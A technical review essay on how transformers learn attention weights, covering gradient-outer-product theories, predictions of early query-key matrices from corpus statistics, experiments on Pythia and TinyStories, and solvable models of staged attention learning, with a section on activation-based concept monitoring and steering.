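gradient for W_Q^T W_K = average over texts of [sum over i, j of δ_ij × x_i x_j^T / √d]

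Here x_i and x_j are the residual streams at the query's and key's positions, and δ_ij is the derivative of the loss with respect to score(i, j). Each term involves a pair of positions, so this matrix does contain the pairing. Suppose the model would predict better if French words attended more to English words. Then δ_ij is negative for those pairs, and gradient descent raises the entry of W_Q^T W_K that links a French query to an English key, which moves the weights towards Head B and away from Head A.

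*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) derives gradients of this kind for a toy transformer with two attention layers. It shows that when the key-query matrices start at zero, the gradients can focus attention on the correct pairs if the previous layer's output matrices already encode the necessary associations. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) also derives formulas from gradients, and these closely match the matrices that a three-layer attention model learns early in training.

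This gradient is a different object from the AGOP, however, and computing an AGOP over both positions at once isn't enough. In the French and English example, we could stack x_i and x_j into one vector of four coordinates and compute the AGOP of the score with respect to that vector. If all four combinations of French and English words are equally common, Head A and Head B have the same 4-by-4 matrix, because averaging over the combinations removes the difference between them. The reply therefore needs a new conjecture about the gradient of the product W_Q^T W_K, rather than a wider use of the old one.

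No one seems to have published a test of such a conjecture on a trained language model. In the nearest work, which concerns other parts of the head, Ziyin and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter transformer with six layers and eight heads per layer on web text. For each head, they compared how its outputs vary across inputs with how the gradients at those outputs vary. The two patterns matched more closely than in either of two chance-like baselines, which used random projections (similarity near 0.14) and the outputs of different heads. The strengths of the output directions grew as a power of the corresponding gradient strengths, with an exponent of roughly 3 in the first layer, 2 in the second and 1 in later layers. These findings concern what a head writes into the residual stream, so they don't show how W_Q and W_K produced its attention weights.

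*How Does Orthogonalization Adapt to the Neural Network Hessian Structure?* (2026) examines gradients of the query, key, value and output matrices in Qwen, Granite and Llama models of about a billion parameters, with 25 random initialisations of each model. It forms a separate outer-product matrix for each of the four types and finds that the diagonal stands out in all of them. But the models were untrained, so there were no learned features to compare with the gradients, and treating the matrices separately leaves out the pairing again.

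### What an average over prompts hides

Any such conjecture would still describe averages, not what a head attends to on a particular prompt. These averages also give some prompts and positions more weight than others.

When an attention head divides its weight between two tokens, with weight w on the first, a slight rise in the first token's score changes w at the rate w(1 − w). This rate is 0.25 at an even split but about 0.001 when w is 0.999, because almost all the weight is already on the first token. The gradient of the head's output with respect to the query shrinks by the same factor. The AGOP multiplies gradients by themselves, so, other things being equal, a prompt with an even split counts about 60,000 times as much as one where w is 0.999. An AGOP for the queries therefore mostly reflects what would shift the head's attention on prompts where the split is close to even. Those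 prompts may be unusual if the head usually puts nearly all its weight on one token.

Some positions also have far larger gradients than others. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) measured the gradient of the loss at the input of the attention layers in models including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times as long as the average for other early tokens, which is a factor of 100 to 10,000 when squared. If all the other tokens in a 1,000-token text had gradients of ordinary length, the first token would make up about 9% of the total squared length at the low end of this range and 91% at the high end. An AGOP of the loss that pooled every position could therefore consist largely of the first token's gradients.

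The query matrix is an exception. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever its query, and its query gradient is exactly zero, as *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* notes. The query's AGOP and the key's can therefore emphasise very different positions even when averaged over the same texts, which is another reason not to infer the pairing from the two separately.

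### Finding concepts in order to monitor and steer a model

Belkin's group put the AGOP to practical use in language models while the theory's application to attention remained unsettled. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses it to find concept vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to ideas such as "toxic" or "written in Mandarin". The method starts with prompts that involve the concept and prompts that don't. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes using 100 of each for "conspiracy theorist". The researchers run the language model on the prompts, record its activations at each layer, and train a Recursive Feature Machine to tell the two sets apart. The strongest direction in that machine's AGOP is the concept vector v for the layer.

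For monitoring, the researchers combine predictions based on the activations of several layers and use them to flag text. For steering, they change the activations h while the model is writing:

new h = h + εv

A positive ε strengthens the concept, and a negative one weakens it. Steering could make Llama-3.1-8B answer a question about Cam Newton, the American football player, as if it were about Isaac Newton. It could also make the model translate a Python program into JavaScript. Of 15 translations that GPT-4o had given top marks, 14 ran and passed at least five test cases.

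The table uses F1 scores to compare the monitoring results for Llama-3.3-70B with those from simpler ways of finding directions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector both catches most of the bad cases and raises few false alarms.

| Content to detect | Best result with an RFM | Best result with only linear or logistic regression | GPT-4o judging the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content (AgentHarm) | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.127 |
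| Toxic content (ToxicChat) | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.544 |
| Untruthful content (TruthGen) | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.899 |

Reading the activations worked better than asking GPT-4o, but on two of the three tasks the AGOP made almost no difference compared with ordinary regression. Regression fits one set of coefficients to the activations and involves no theory of how the language model learned. So the concept directions must be fairly easy to find, and finding them can't be strong evidence for the AGOP theory. RFMs had a clearer advantage in some of the steering tests, including translating programs and the two Newtons.

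The method became faster and broader. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), the version published in *Science* in February 2026 covered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and favourite places. Finding a concept and steering towards it took less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor and required fewer than 500 training samples. The researchers couldn't test closed commercial models such as Claude, because the method needs access to a model's activations.

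These experiments don't test the ansatz, because they use the AGOP of the RFM, a separate predictor that the researchers trained on labels they had chosen. They didn't compare this AGOP with the language model's weights. The RFM can find linear structures in the language model without explaining how they arise in training, which the paper itself calls "mysterious". The paper also leaves open why a direction that distinguishes English from Chinese can make a model translate. Two groups of points can be easy to separate along one direction while the shift that maps one onto the other lies along a different one.

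Successful steering also does not show that the direction acts through attention. Adding v to the residual stream changes the queries, keys and values of later heads and the inputs of later MLPs. If the model starts writing in Mandarin, any of these could be the cause. An experiment would have to hold some of them fixed to find out whether the heads had begun to attend to different tokens.

In a later version of the method, researchers measure attention and use it as an input. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) found that the results depended heavily on which token's activations the RFM received. It compared four tokens that end every prompt in Llama-3.1-8B's chat format. Steering worked for 74.5% of fears with a marker that opens the header of the model's turn, but for only 10.3%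 with the marker that closes that header. For moods, the figures were 72.5% and 99.0%.

These prompts activate a concept with a prefix, such as an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore picked, at each layer, whichever of the four tokens attended most to the prefix. This let them steer 78.2% of the 512 concepts, up from 49.3% with the earlier method's fixed token. Two further changes that also used attention to the prefix raised the share to about 95%. Choosing the token this way also improved other methods of finding directions, including linear regression. An AGOP has no information about positions, so the researchers got that information from the attention weights, which a theory of attention would have to explain.

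### Loss-sensitive directions during training

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to the theory's original subject, because it computes an AGOP from the language model itself and follows it through training. It examines two open models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Belkin is a coauthor.

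They took gradients of the next-token loss rather than of the model's output, which avoids a problem that Ziyin and colleagues found in the ansatz. If we rescale one of a network's outputs and adjust the loss to compensate, training produces the same weights in the earlier layers, and the gradient of the loss stays the same. But the AGOP of the outputs changes, so an ansatz that uses it can't hold for both versions.

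Wang and colleagues studied when the loss becomes sensitive to the directions that encode a concept, such as a word's part of speech. At each checkpoint they trained a probe, a linear predictor, to identify the concept from the residual stream. They then calculated what share of the gradients' squared length lay in the directions the probe used. In a stream of 1,000 dimensions, ten random directions would capture 1% on average. If the probe's ten directions capture 4%, that is four times the chance level, or 2 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. A control probe trained on randomly assigned labels might capture 2%, which scores 1. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the two scores, here 1, Concept Energy.

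For 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, Concept Energy first peaked before the probe's performance rose most steeply. This order suggests that the loss is sensitive to a concept's directions before the concept becomes much easier to read from the activations. But the counts depend on the choice of point on the energy curve. They fall to 8 and 7 with the highest peak instead of the first, and to 4 in each model with the point at which half of the total energy has accumulated. About 45% of the layer-by-layer curves had more than one peak, so many concepts had no single moment of learning.

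In one case, Wang and colleagues also compared Concept Energy with the model's accuracy. The smaller Pythia's sensitivity to whether a verb should be singular or plural peaked around step 357 of training, and its accuracy on grammatical agreement rose fastest around step 1,414. They caution that Concept Energy doesn't show that a model relies on a concept, because it measures gradients and involves no intervention.

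The study doesn't test the ansatz either, since it doesn't compare the AGOP with the neural feature matrix of any layer. Its gradients come from the residual stream, which mixes the effects of attention heads and MLPs. A peak for part of speech could therefore arise because a head learned to attend from verbs to nouns, or because an MLP learned to process nouns differently while every head attended as before.

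## Predicting early attention weights from the statistics of text

The AGOP has to be computed from a trained network, and it leaves out how an attention head pairs queries with keys. A theory that predicted the query-key matrix from the training text alone would avoid both limitations. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (ICLR 2026), Shawn Im, Changdae Oh, Zhen Fang and Sharon Li derive such a prediction for the start of training. They calculate the gradient for the product W_Q^T W_K, which does contain the pairing, in a model that has barely begun to learn.

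### Why the first steps are predictable

The gradients in a trained transformer are hard to write down because every weight matrix affects the gradients of the others. If all the weights start at or near zero, most of these effects vanish at first. The untrained model gives every word in its vocabulary the same probability, and its heads attend equally to all the available words. The first updates therefore depend only on how the training text differs from these uniform predictions.

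The matrices start to change in a fixed order. The output matrix, which turns the final residual stream into predictions, is the only one to change in the first step. The value matrix has no gradient until the second step, because nothing a head copies can affect the predictions while the output matrix is zero. The query-key matrix starts to change in the third step, because where a head attends makes no difference until the value matrix has changed.

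After s steps with a learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, Im and colleagues show that the weights are approximately:

output matrix ≈ sη × B

value matrix ≈ [s(s−1)/2] η² × (a product of B and C)

query-key matrix ≈ [s(s−1)(s−2)/3 + s(s−1)(s−2)(s−3)/8] η⁴ × Q

B, C and Q are fixed matrices that anyone can compute from the training text without training a model. These expressions are the "leading terms" of the weights. The corrections contain extra factors of sη, so they stay small as long as sη does. After five steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the three multipliers are 0.025, 0.00025 and 0.00000002. Attention therefore starts changing last and changes by far the most slowly.

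### Bigrams, interchangeability and context

Suppose the whole training corpus is "the pond has fish", "the lake has fish" and "the nest has birds". It has seven distinct words, and the model makes nine predictions, three per sentence.

The bigram statistic B records which words directly follow which:

B(a, b) = P(a) × [P(b follows a) − 1/7]

P(a) is the share of the nine predictions that the model makes from the word a, and 1/7 is the probability that the untrained model gives every word. The model makes three of the nine predictions from "has", and the next word is "fish" in two of those three. B(has, fish) is therefore 1/3 × (2/3 − 1/7), or about 0.175, while B(has, birds) is about 0.063.

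The interchangeability statistic S is high for words that tend to follow the same words:

S(a, b) = sum over all words k of B(k, a) × B(k, b)

S(fish, birds) is positive, at 0.014, because both words follow "has", while S(fish, pond) is −0.011. The statistic also tends to be higher for common words, which can give odd results. For example, "birds" scores 0.014 with "fish" but only 0.007 with itself, because "fish" is twice as common.

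The context statistic C includes words further back. In "the pond has fish", each of the three words before "fish" gets a third of a point. Adding up these points over the corpus and dividing by the nine predictions gives 0.037 for "pond" before "fish" and 0 for "nest" before "fish". The last step is to subtract each earlier word's average over all the words that might follow it, which leaves 0.024 for "pond" and −0.013 for "nest".

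Im and colleagues computed all three for TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. B linked "red" with "ball" and "truck". S linked "happy" with "sad" and "excited", which can fill the same gap in a sentence although their meanings differ. C linked "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "boat".

### Building the predicted query-key matrix

The matrix Q combines these statistics in four steps:

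1. Multiply S by C to get a table M that scores every earlier word against every possible next word. An earlier word scores well for "fish" if it tends to come before "fish" or before words interchangeable with it.
2. At each position in the corpus, look up the word that really came next and score all the words so far against it. At "has" in "the pond has fish", the scores in thousandths are −2.29 for "the", 0.65 for "pond" and 3.00 for "has".
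3. Subtract the average of these scores and divide by the number of words available, here three. This gives −0.91, 0.07 and 0.85.
4. Add each result to the entry of Q for the current word and the earlier word, so that 0.07 goes to the query "has" and the key "pond". Then average over all the positions in the corpus.

The third step comes from the softmax, in which one word can gain attention only if others lose it. The table M appears because, at this stage, it also describes how a head's output affects predictions. When a head attends to "pond", its value matrix and the output matrix together raise or lower the prediction of "fish" in proportion to the score of "pond" for "fish" in M. A positive result in step 3 therefore means that attending to that word would have helped predict the correct next word more than attending to an average earlier word. Gradient descent raises the attention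 scores of such pairs.

The head's attention weights can't depend on the next word, so its scores for the query "has" average over everything that followed "has" in training. In the three-sentence corpus, Q scores "has" itself highest for this query, then "pond" and "lake", then "nest", and "the" lowest. This order is reasonable for predicting an animal, because "the" comes before every kind of word.

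The prediction is coarse, though. For the next word "birds", M gives "pond" a score of 0.23 thousandths and "nest" a score of −0.03 thousandths, although "birds" only ever comes after "nest" in the corpus. This happens because "birds" picks up the associations of "fish", a more common word. A model that followed these statistics would have learned which words signal an animal, but would be poor at predicting which animal.

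### What the derivation assumes

The derivation uses a model with attention layers but no MLPs. Words have one-hot embeddings, meaning each has its own dimension in the residual stream, so a vocabulary of 3,000 words needs 3,000 dimensions. Each layer has one head, with a single query-key matrix in place of separate W_Q and W_K. The model is realistic in other ways. It keeps the residual stream, lets each word attend only to earlier ones, and learns a preference for certain distances between words. The theory has a similar formula for this preference. All the layers train at the same time on the ordinary next-word objective. But the theory predicts the same matrix Q for every layer, so it can't explain how heads come to differ.

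The merged matrix makes the start of training simpler than it is in a real transformer. With separate matrices, the gradient for W_Q contains W_K as a factor, and vice versa, so if both start near zero, both grow slowly at first. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer model with separate matrices and trained embeddings. The embeddings first line up along one direction set by word frequency, and when attention starts to grow, it shifts towards the most frequent word, whichever word is attending. Small models trained on TinyStories and on Wikipedia text showed the same early preference, for tokens such as "the", "a" and blank space, but it later faded. The mathematical analysis assumes that the next word depends only on the current one, so earlier words carry no extra information. Still, the preference on real text suggests that raw frequency may shape early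 attention more than the merged-matrix theory implies.

The theorem also limits the size of the starting weights and the number of steps. For three layers and texts of 200 words, sη must not exceed 1/36, which allows five steps at a learning rate of 0.005. Even then, the theorem guarantees little about attention, because the error it permits in the query-key matrix after five steps is more than 200 times as large as the predicted matrix. In principle, the learned matrix could point in quite a different direction from the predicted one. If the weights start at exactly zero, the guarantee becomes useful at much smaller learning rates. At practical learning rates, support for the theory comes from experiments.

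### The match on TinyStories

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on TinyStories, using only stories made up of the 3,000 most common words. They made 100 passes over 65,536 texts in batches of 2,048, for a total of 3,200 updates. At a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned matrices never fell below 0.998, and for attention it never fell below 0.9995. The match was about as close over ten passes in a version that used a vocabulary of 10,000 subword tokens.

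This agreement is much better than the theorem guarantees, and it lasted for 640 times as many steps. But the model had not changed much in that time because the steps were small. At this learning rate, 100 passes correspond to roughly ten at the rate of 0.05 used in a longer test.

At the higher rate, all the similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. A similarity of 0.7 means that the predicted direction accounts for about half of a matrix's squared length, though similarity between whole matrices can hide differences that matter for a particular text. Meanwhile, the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 8.00 to 5.35. A model gets 8.00 by giving all 3,000 words the same probability, and 5.35 is equivalent to choosing among about 210 equally likely words. By the end, the model had clearly learned something but was still a weak predictor.

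The researchers then tested whether the predicted part of each matrix affected the model's loss. In the model trained at the higher rate, they removed the component of one matrix that lay along its prediction and measured the loss again. The loss before the removal was 5.349.

| Matrix changed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 5.350 | 5.352 | 5.361 |
| Value | 6.192 | 6.526 | 6.520 |

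Removing the predicted part of the output matrix raised the loss to 8.287, worse than guessing uniformly. Removing the predicted part of the attention weights raised the loss by at most 0.012, about half a percent of the total reduction from training. Im and colleagues note that the theory predicts this order of effects, because the attention weights receive the smallest updates.

This is the paper's most important result on what models attend to, and it isn't encouraging. The theory accurately describes a large part of the query-key matrices, but that part contributed almost nothing to the model's predictions. The value matrices did matter, so the model was using earlier words. It may have been mixing them almost evenly, in which case small differences in their attention weights would have little effect. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because it changed one layer at a time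 and left the rest of each query-key matrix in place.

### The comparison with Pythia

Im and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B, which is larger than the two Pythia models in the previous section, at checkpoints up to step 512. These checkpoints cover the first 0.4% of training, which ran for 143,000 steps according to *Tending Towards Stability* (2024).

Pythia has MLPs, many heads per layer and learned embeddings, so its query-key matrices don't directly list scores for pairs of tokens. To get these scores, the researchers gave the model each token in its vocabulary as a separate one-token text and recorded the vector that entered each layer. They averaged the query-key products of all the heads in the layer and used the recorded vectors to turn this average into a table of scores between tokens. They then computed the table's covariance matrix, which shows how similar the tokens' patterns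 of scores are, and compared it with the covariance matrix of the predicted Q.

Early in training, the predicted and actual attention weights agreed strongly in every layer except the first. The agreement then weakened, starting with the earlier layers. Im and colleagues also compared individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24. Heads in layer 2 took longer to resemble the prediction. Heads in layer 13 diverged from one another quickest, which suggests that heads specialise first in the middle of the network.

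The predicted matrices came from 100,000 texts in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Pythia was trained on a different corpus, the Pile (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*). The mismatch probably makes the agreement more impressive, since the statistics must be common to much English text. Repeating the analysis with a third corpus, FineWeb, gave very similar results for the embeddings.

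But this comparison is limited as evidence about attention, because covariance matrices don't record which tokens attend to which. In the previous section's example, a French word attended mostly to French words in Head A and to English words in Head B. The heads' score tables, [1 0; 0 1] and [0 1; 1 0], have the same covariance matrix. A model could therefore match the prediction perfectly in this test and still attend to the opposite words.

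The agreement might not come from the query-key matrices. The researchers multiplied these matrices by the token vectors on both sides, and by then the token vectors matched the theory's predictions in almost every layer. If those vectors are similar for related words, even a random query-key matrix will tend to give related words similar scores. The exception in the first layer fits this explanation, because the vectors entering that layer have not yet passed through an MLP, and in a separate test the first MLP gave them much of the predicted structure. Repeating the comparison with random query-key matrices and the same token vectors would show how much the learned attention weights contribute, but the paper doesn't include this control.

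The procedure also can't test how a head divides its attention between words, because in a text of one token the head has to put all its weight on that token. In a real text, the vectors that enter later layers also contain what earlier heads copied from other words, as in the Zambia example. Averaging over heads is a further problem, because a head that strengthens attention between a pair of words can cancel out one that weakens it. The test is good evidence that Pythia learns the predicted associations between words very early, but it doesn't show whether they determine what any head attends to in a sentence.

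### When attention to real text takes shape

Other work on Pythia supports the theory's account of what models learn first. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested checkpoints on artificial text that matched the Pile only in its word frequencies or its bigrams. The models got better at predicting this text early in training, then temporarily got worse as they began to rely on more complex patterns. Michaelov and colleagues examined 1,418 checkpoints of several kinds of model, with up to 12 billion parameters, and found that predictions first tracked the frequency of single words, then bigrams, then longer sequences. One would expect this order if the output matrix learns bigrams while attention is still negligible.

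Attention to real text seems to take shape later. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured the attention each token in a passage receives, averaged over all heads and all the positions that attend to it. The resulting pattern is largely the same across trained models from different companies. To find out when it appears, the researchers compared 28 checkpoints of Pythia-410M with the average of four other trained models.

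The agreement stayed near zero until Pythia predicted text better than a bigram model. It then rose quickly and had nearly reached its final correlation of 0.84 by step 8,000. This evidence comes from one training run and 60 short passages, but it fits the TinyStories experiment, in which removing the attention predicted for the earliest phase hardly affected the loss. Language models may therefore learn much of what they attend to in real text only after the phase that the leading terms describe.

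Maiorca and colleagues also tested how well text properties predict this shared pattern in fully trained models. Using a word's frequency, form, predictability, grammatical role and position, they predicted how much attention it receives with a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.88 using a single other model's attention. Grammatical role was the best predictor of the five, ahead of frequency. Interchangeability captures some of a word's grammatical role, since words with the same role tend to follow the same words. But grammatical role here includes how a word connects to others in its particular sentence, which corpus-wide averages such as B, S and C don't capture.

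## Solvable models in which attention is learned in stages

The formulas for early weights lose accuracy as the weights grow. To follow attention beyond this early stage, theorists have simplified the task and the model until they can solve, or closely approximate, the whole training run. In many of these models, the loss stays nearly flat for a long time, drops suddenly and then flattens again. The model learns one more component at each drop. Theorists first worked out this pattern for linear networks and later extended it to attention.

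### Why training waits and then jumps

The smallest two-layer network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Suppose it has to learn to multiply by a target s, with a loss of ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent in very small steps changes the weights at these rates:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each rate contains the other weight as a factor, so if both weights start near zero, both barely move. If they start out equal, their product u = ab follows:

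du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The growth rate of u therefore depends on its current size. With s = 4 and both weights starting at 0.01, u starts at 0.0001 and grows at a rate of 0.0008. When u is halfway to the target, it grows at a rate of 8, which is 10,000 times as fast. A single weight fitted to the same target would instead grow fastest at the start, when its error is largest.

The point a = b = 0 is a saddle point. The gradient there is zero, but the loss falls if both weights move away from zero with the same sign. Training that starts near a saddle point stays near it for a while before moving away.

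An earlier section used a linear network whose target was diag(4, 1). If the weights line up with the two coordinates, each coordinate follows the equation independently, with s = 4 for the first and s = 1 for the second. When both start from 0.0001, the stronger component reaches 90% of its target at time 1.60, but the weaker one reaches 10% only at time 3.51. Between those times, the loss hardly changes. In larger linear networks, the components are the singular directions of the relation between inputs and outputs, and training from small weights learns them one by one, strongest first.

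### Linear attention learns one direction at a time

In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) found the same behaviour in a simplified attention layer. Their task is in-context regression, where each prompt contains N worked examples and one new input x_q. Each example pairs a vector x_n, such as the size and age of a flat, with a label y_n, such as its price. The label is always w · x_n, where the coefficients w are fixed within a prompt but change between prompts. The model has to infer w from the examples to predict the label of x_q.

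Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the scores themselves as weights. In the simplest version, a head has a query vector q, a key vector k and a single number v for its value weight:

head's output = v × (q · x_q) × average over n of [(k · x_n) × y_n]

This is a product of three trained quantities, so it behaves like ab with one more factor. The components it can learn are the eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue λ measures how much the inputs vary along that direction. During a drop in the loss, one head's q and k grow and line up with a new eigenvector, while the other heads stay roughly as they were. If q, k and v all have the same small size, also written v, that size grows at first as:

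dv/dt ≈ λ² × v²

The wait is then about 1/(λ² × starting size). From the same starting size, a direction with λ = 0.1 takes 16 times as long as one with λ = 0.4. Halving the starting size doubles the wait, which is a stronger dependence than with two factors.

Zhang and colleagues simulated four heads on inputs with eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the loss fell in four drops. For long prompts, the theory predicts that the loss plateaus at the sum of the eigenvalues the model has yet to learn, which gives 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If training stops on a plateau, the model performs regression using only the directions it has learned.

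If the query and key matrices are merged, a full matrix U replaces the two vectors, and a single number v multiplies all of it. Once v has grown, every direction in U receives a strong gradient, so the loss drops only once. The merged model has only two fixed points, where training could come to rest, one with all weights at zero and the other at the solution. With separate vectors and D input dimensions, there are 2^D fixed points, one for each set of directions the model might have learned. With four dimensions, training from small weights visits five of the 16. Both versions end at the same solution.

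The number of plateaus also depends on the size of the heads. When a head has R pairs of query and key vectors that share one value weight, the first pair is learned only after the value weight grows, but the others then follow quickly. On inputs with eight dimensions, Zhang and colleagues saw eight clear plateaus with R = 1, four with R = 2 and two with R = 4. If that pattern held, a layer of GPT-2 small would go through about 12 plateaus in training, one for each head, rather than 768.

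### Heads as neurons

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, treat these plateaus and drops as a case of something more general. Their method, AGF for short, approximates the training of two-layer networks from small weights. It sorts neurons into dormant ones, which are still too small to affect the output, and active ones. An attention head with one query vector and one key vector counts as a neuron. Training alternates between two steps:

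1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output would best match the network's remaining error. The loss stays flat until one of them grows large enough to become active.
2. The active neurons adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, and the dormant neurons start again from there.

For linear attention, the best direction in step 1 is always the strongest eigenvector that no active head has learned. After k rounds, the model computes:

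prediction = sum over i ≤ k, n ≤ N of [y_n × (x_n · e_i) × (e_i · x_q)] / [T + (N + 1)λ_i]

Here e_i is the i-th eigenvector, and T is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The sum over i runs over the active heads, and y_n is the label that the head copies from example n. The factor x_n · e_i comes from the key and measures how far example n lies along the head's direction, while e_i · x_q comes from the query and measures the same for the new input.

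Dividing by the denominator turns the sum over examples into an estimate of w's coefficient along e_i. On average, the sum of y_n × (x_n · e_i) is Nλ_i times that coefficient, so dividing by (N + 1)λ_i alone would nearly recover it. Adding T to the denominator shrinks the estimate to allow for the noise in a small sample. With 31 examples and the four eigenvalues above, the head for the strongest direction recovers 90% of its coefficient on average, and the head for the weakest recovers 74%.

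Unlike the neural feature ansatz, this formula includes the pairing of queries with keys. A head's query and key use the same eigenvector, so the head gives positive weight to examples on the same side as the new input and negative weight to those on the opposite side. The theory also predicts which pairing the model learns next.

But the order depends only on how much the inputs vary, because w is equally likely to point in any direction. In text, the direction in which tokens vary most may not be the most useful one for choosing among them. A linear head also doesn't choose among examples in the sense that matters for a language model, because its weight on one example doesn't depend on its scores for the others.

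AGF is also an approximation. Kunin and colleagues proved its convergence to gradient descent only for a simpler kind of linear network, though its predictions closely matched their simulations of linear attention. They note that real loss curves often don't look like staircases. One possible reason is that many small drops overlap and add up to a smooth curve.

### Putting the softmax back

Zhang and colleagues also trained softmax versions of both their models and again saw several drops in loss with separate matrices and one with a merged matrix. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studied several softmax heads on the same kind of task. Early in training, the heads split into a group that gives more weight to examples similar to the new input and a group that gives more weight to opposite ones, and they stayed that way. The two groups' outputs have opposite signs, so together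 they can have the effect of negative weights, which a single softmax head can't produce.

*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) relates training a softmax layer on finite prompts to training linear attention on infinitely long ones. The connection is exact when a prompt contains infinitely many normally distributed inputs, because their softmax-weighted average is then a linear function of the query. Text is far from this case, since a head may have to put nearly all its weight on one token out of hundreds. Linear models remain popular because they are easier to solve. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) again drops the softmax and merges the two matrices.

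*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) keeps the softmax and uses a task that requires attention to particular positions. Each token in its artificial sequences depends on the previous 12, which are divided into three groups of four. Nearer groups have more influence. A transformer with one attention layer and three heads can solve the task by using a separate head for each group.

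At step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each attended to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues call this a change from competition to cooperation. To check that the predictions changed along with the attention, they trained other models that received only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens as input. During training, the main model's predictions came close to those of each of these models in turn.

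In further experiments, the heads learned only the first pattern when all the attention matrices started at exactly zero, because they received identical updates and so stayed identical. When the three groups had equal influence, the model learned one pattern first and then the other two together. Models trained on less data completed fewer stages. With 600 training samples, for example, the model gave the third group very little weight.

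These results directly concern where attention is placed, because the correct pattern is the same for every sequence. That also makes the task easier than language, where the relevant token can be anywhere. The accompanying proof covers a simpler regression version in which each group is a single position. It gives conditions under which nearly identical heads first converge on the dominant pattern and one of them can then diverge.

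In these models, each stage adds to what the model has already learned, but Chen and colleagues found that training can also undo a stage. Early in training, all the embeddings in their one-layer model point the same way. The most frequent word has the longest embedding, so it gets the highest attention scores and the model attends to it first.

As attention grows, it changes the embeddings in turn. The frequent word's embedding moves in the opposite way to those of the rarer words, which shrink. A rare word's scores are all scaled by the length of its own embedding, so the differences between the scores shrink too, and its attention spreads out again. Chen and colleagues call this dilution. Small differences in frequency among the rarer words then give the embeddings a new direction to move in, and the cycle repeats with the next word.

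In the model trained on Wikipedia text, attention from the word "continue" first spread out, then focused on blank space, then spread out again and finally settled on "continue" itself. The last step is probably due partly to the architecture, because this model has no residual stream to carry the current word forward and can use that word only by attending to it. Large language models don't have that constraint. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a trained head's attention pattern from an early stage of training.

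### Attention learns after the output layer

For some tasks, theorists can simplify the training of a feedforward network (one without attention) to a single gradient step on the first layer, followed by full training of the output layer. One step is enough to find useful features. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, proved that the analogous procedure for transformers, which takes one step on the attention weights and then trains the output layer, fails on a very simple task.

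The task is to recognise whether a string of symbols contains one particular symbol, which the model has to discover from labelled strings. A special token attends to the whole string through a softmax. Each symbol i has an attention score α_i and an output weight β_i:

prediction = sum over symbols i of [β_i × total attention on symbol i] − 1

The ideal solution gives the target symbol a much higher score than the rest and an output weight of 2, and gives every other symbol an output weight of 0. The prediction is then close to 1 when the target is present, because the target receives nearly all the attention, and −1 when it is absent.

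The difficulty is in the gradient for α_i, the attention score of symbol i. Raising α_i moves attention towards symbol i and away from the others, which changes the prediction only if the symbol's output weight β_i differs from the average output weight of the symbols receiving attention. The gradient is therefore zero when all the output weights are equal, and when they are random, the attention step follows random differences. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that for any starting output weights, there is a target symbol for which one attention step from uniform attention leaves an error that no later training of the output layer can remove.

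Changing the order of training solves the problem. One step on the output layer gives the target symbol a different weight from the rest, one step on attention then raises its score, and further training of the output layer completes the solution. However, the theorem requires a very large attention step. With 50 symbols and a permitted loss of 0.01, its learning rate must exceed 20,000.

The table gives the accuracy of small models that started from random weights. For the two-symbol task, the plans that train attention used several attention steps instead of one.

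| Order of training | Is one symbol present? | Which token followed this one earlier? | Are two symbols both present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Output, attention, then output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Training the output layer first also matched ordinary joint training on three of the other tasks. The exception was the task with two symbols, for which the model had four heads. Some of those heads may have started with output weights that favoured one of the two symbols, so their attention received a useful gradient from the start. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that the order matters most in small models with few heads. If one head were fixed on each symbol, training the output layer alone would be enough.

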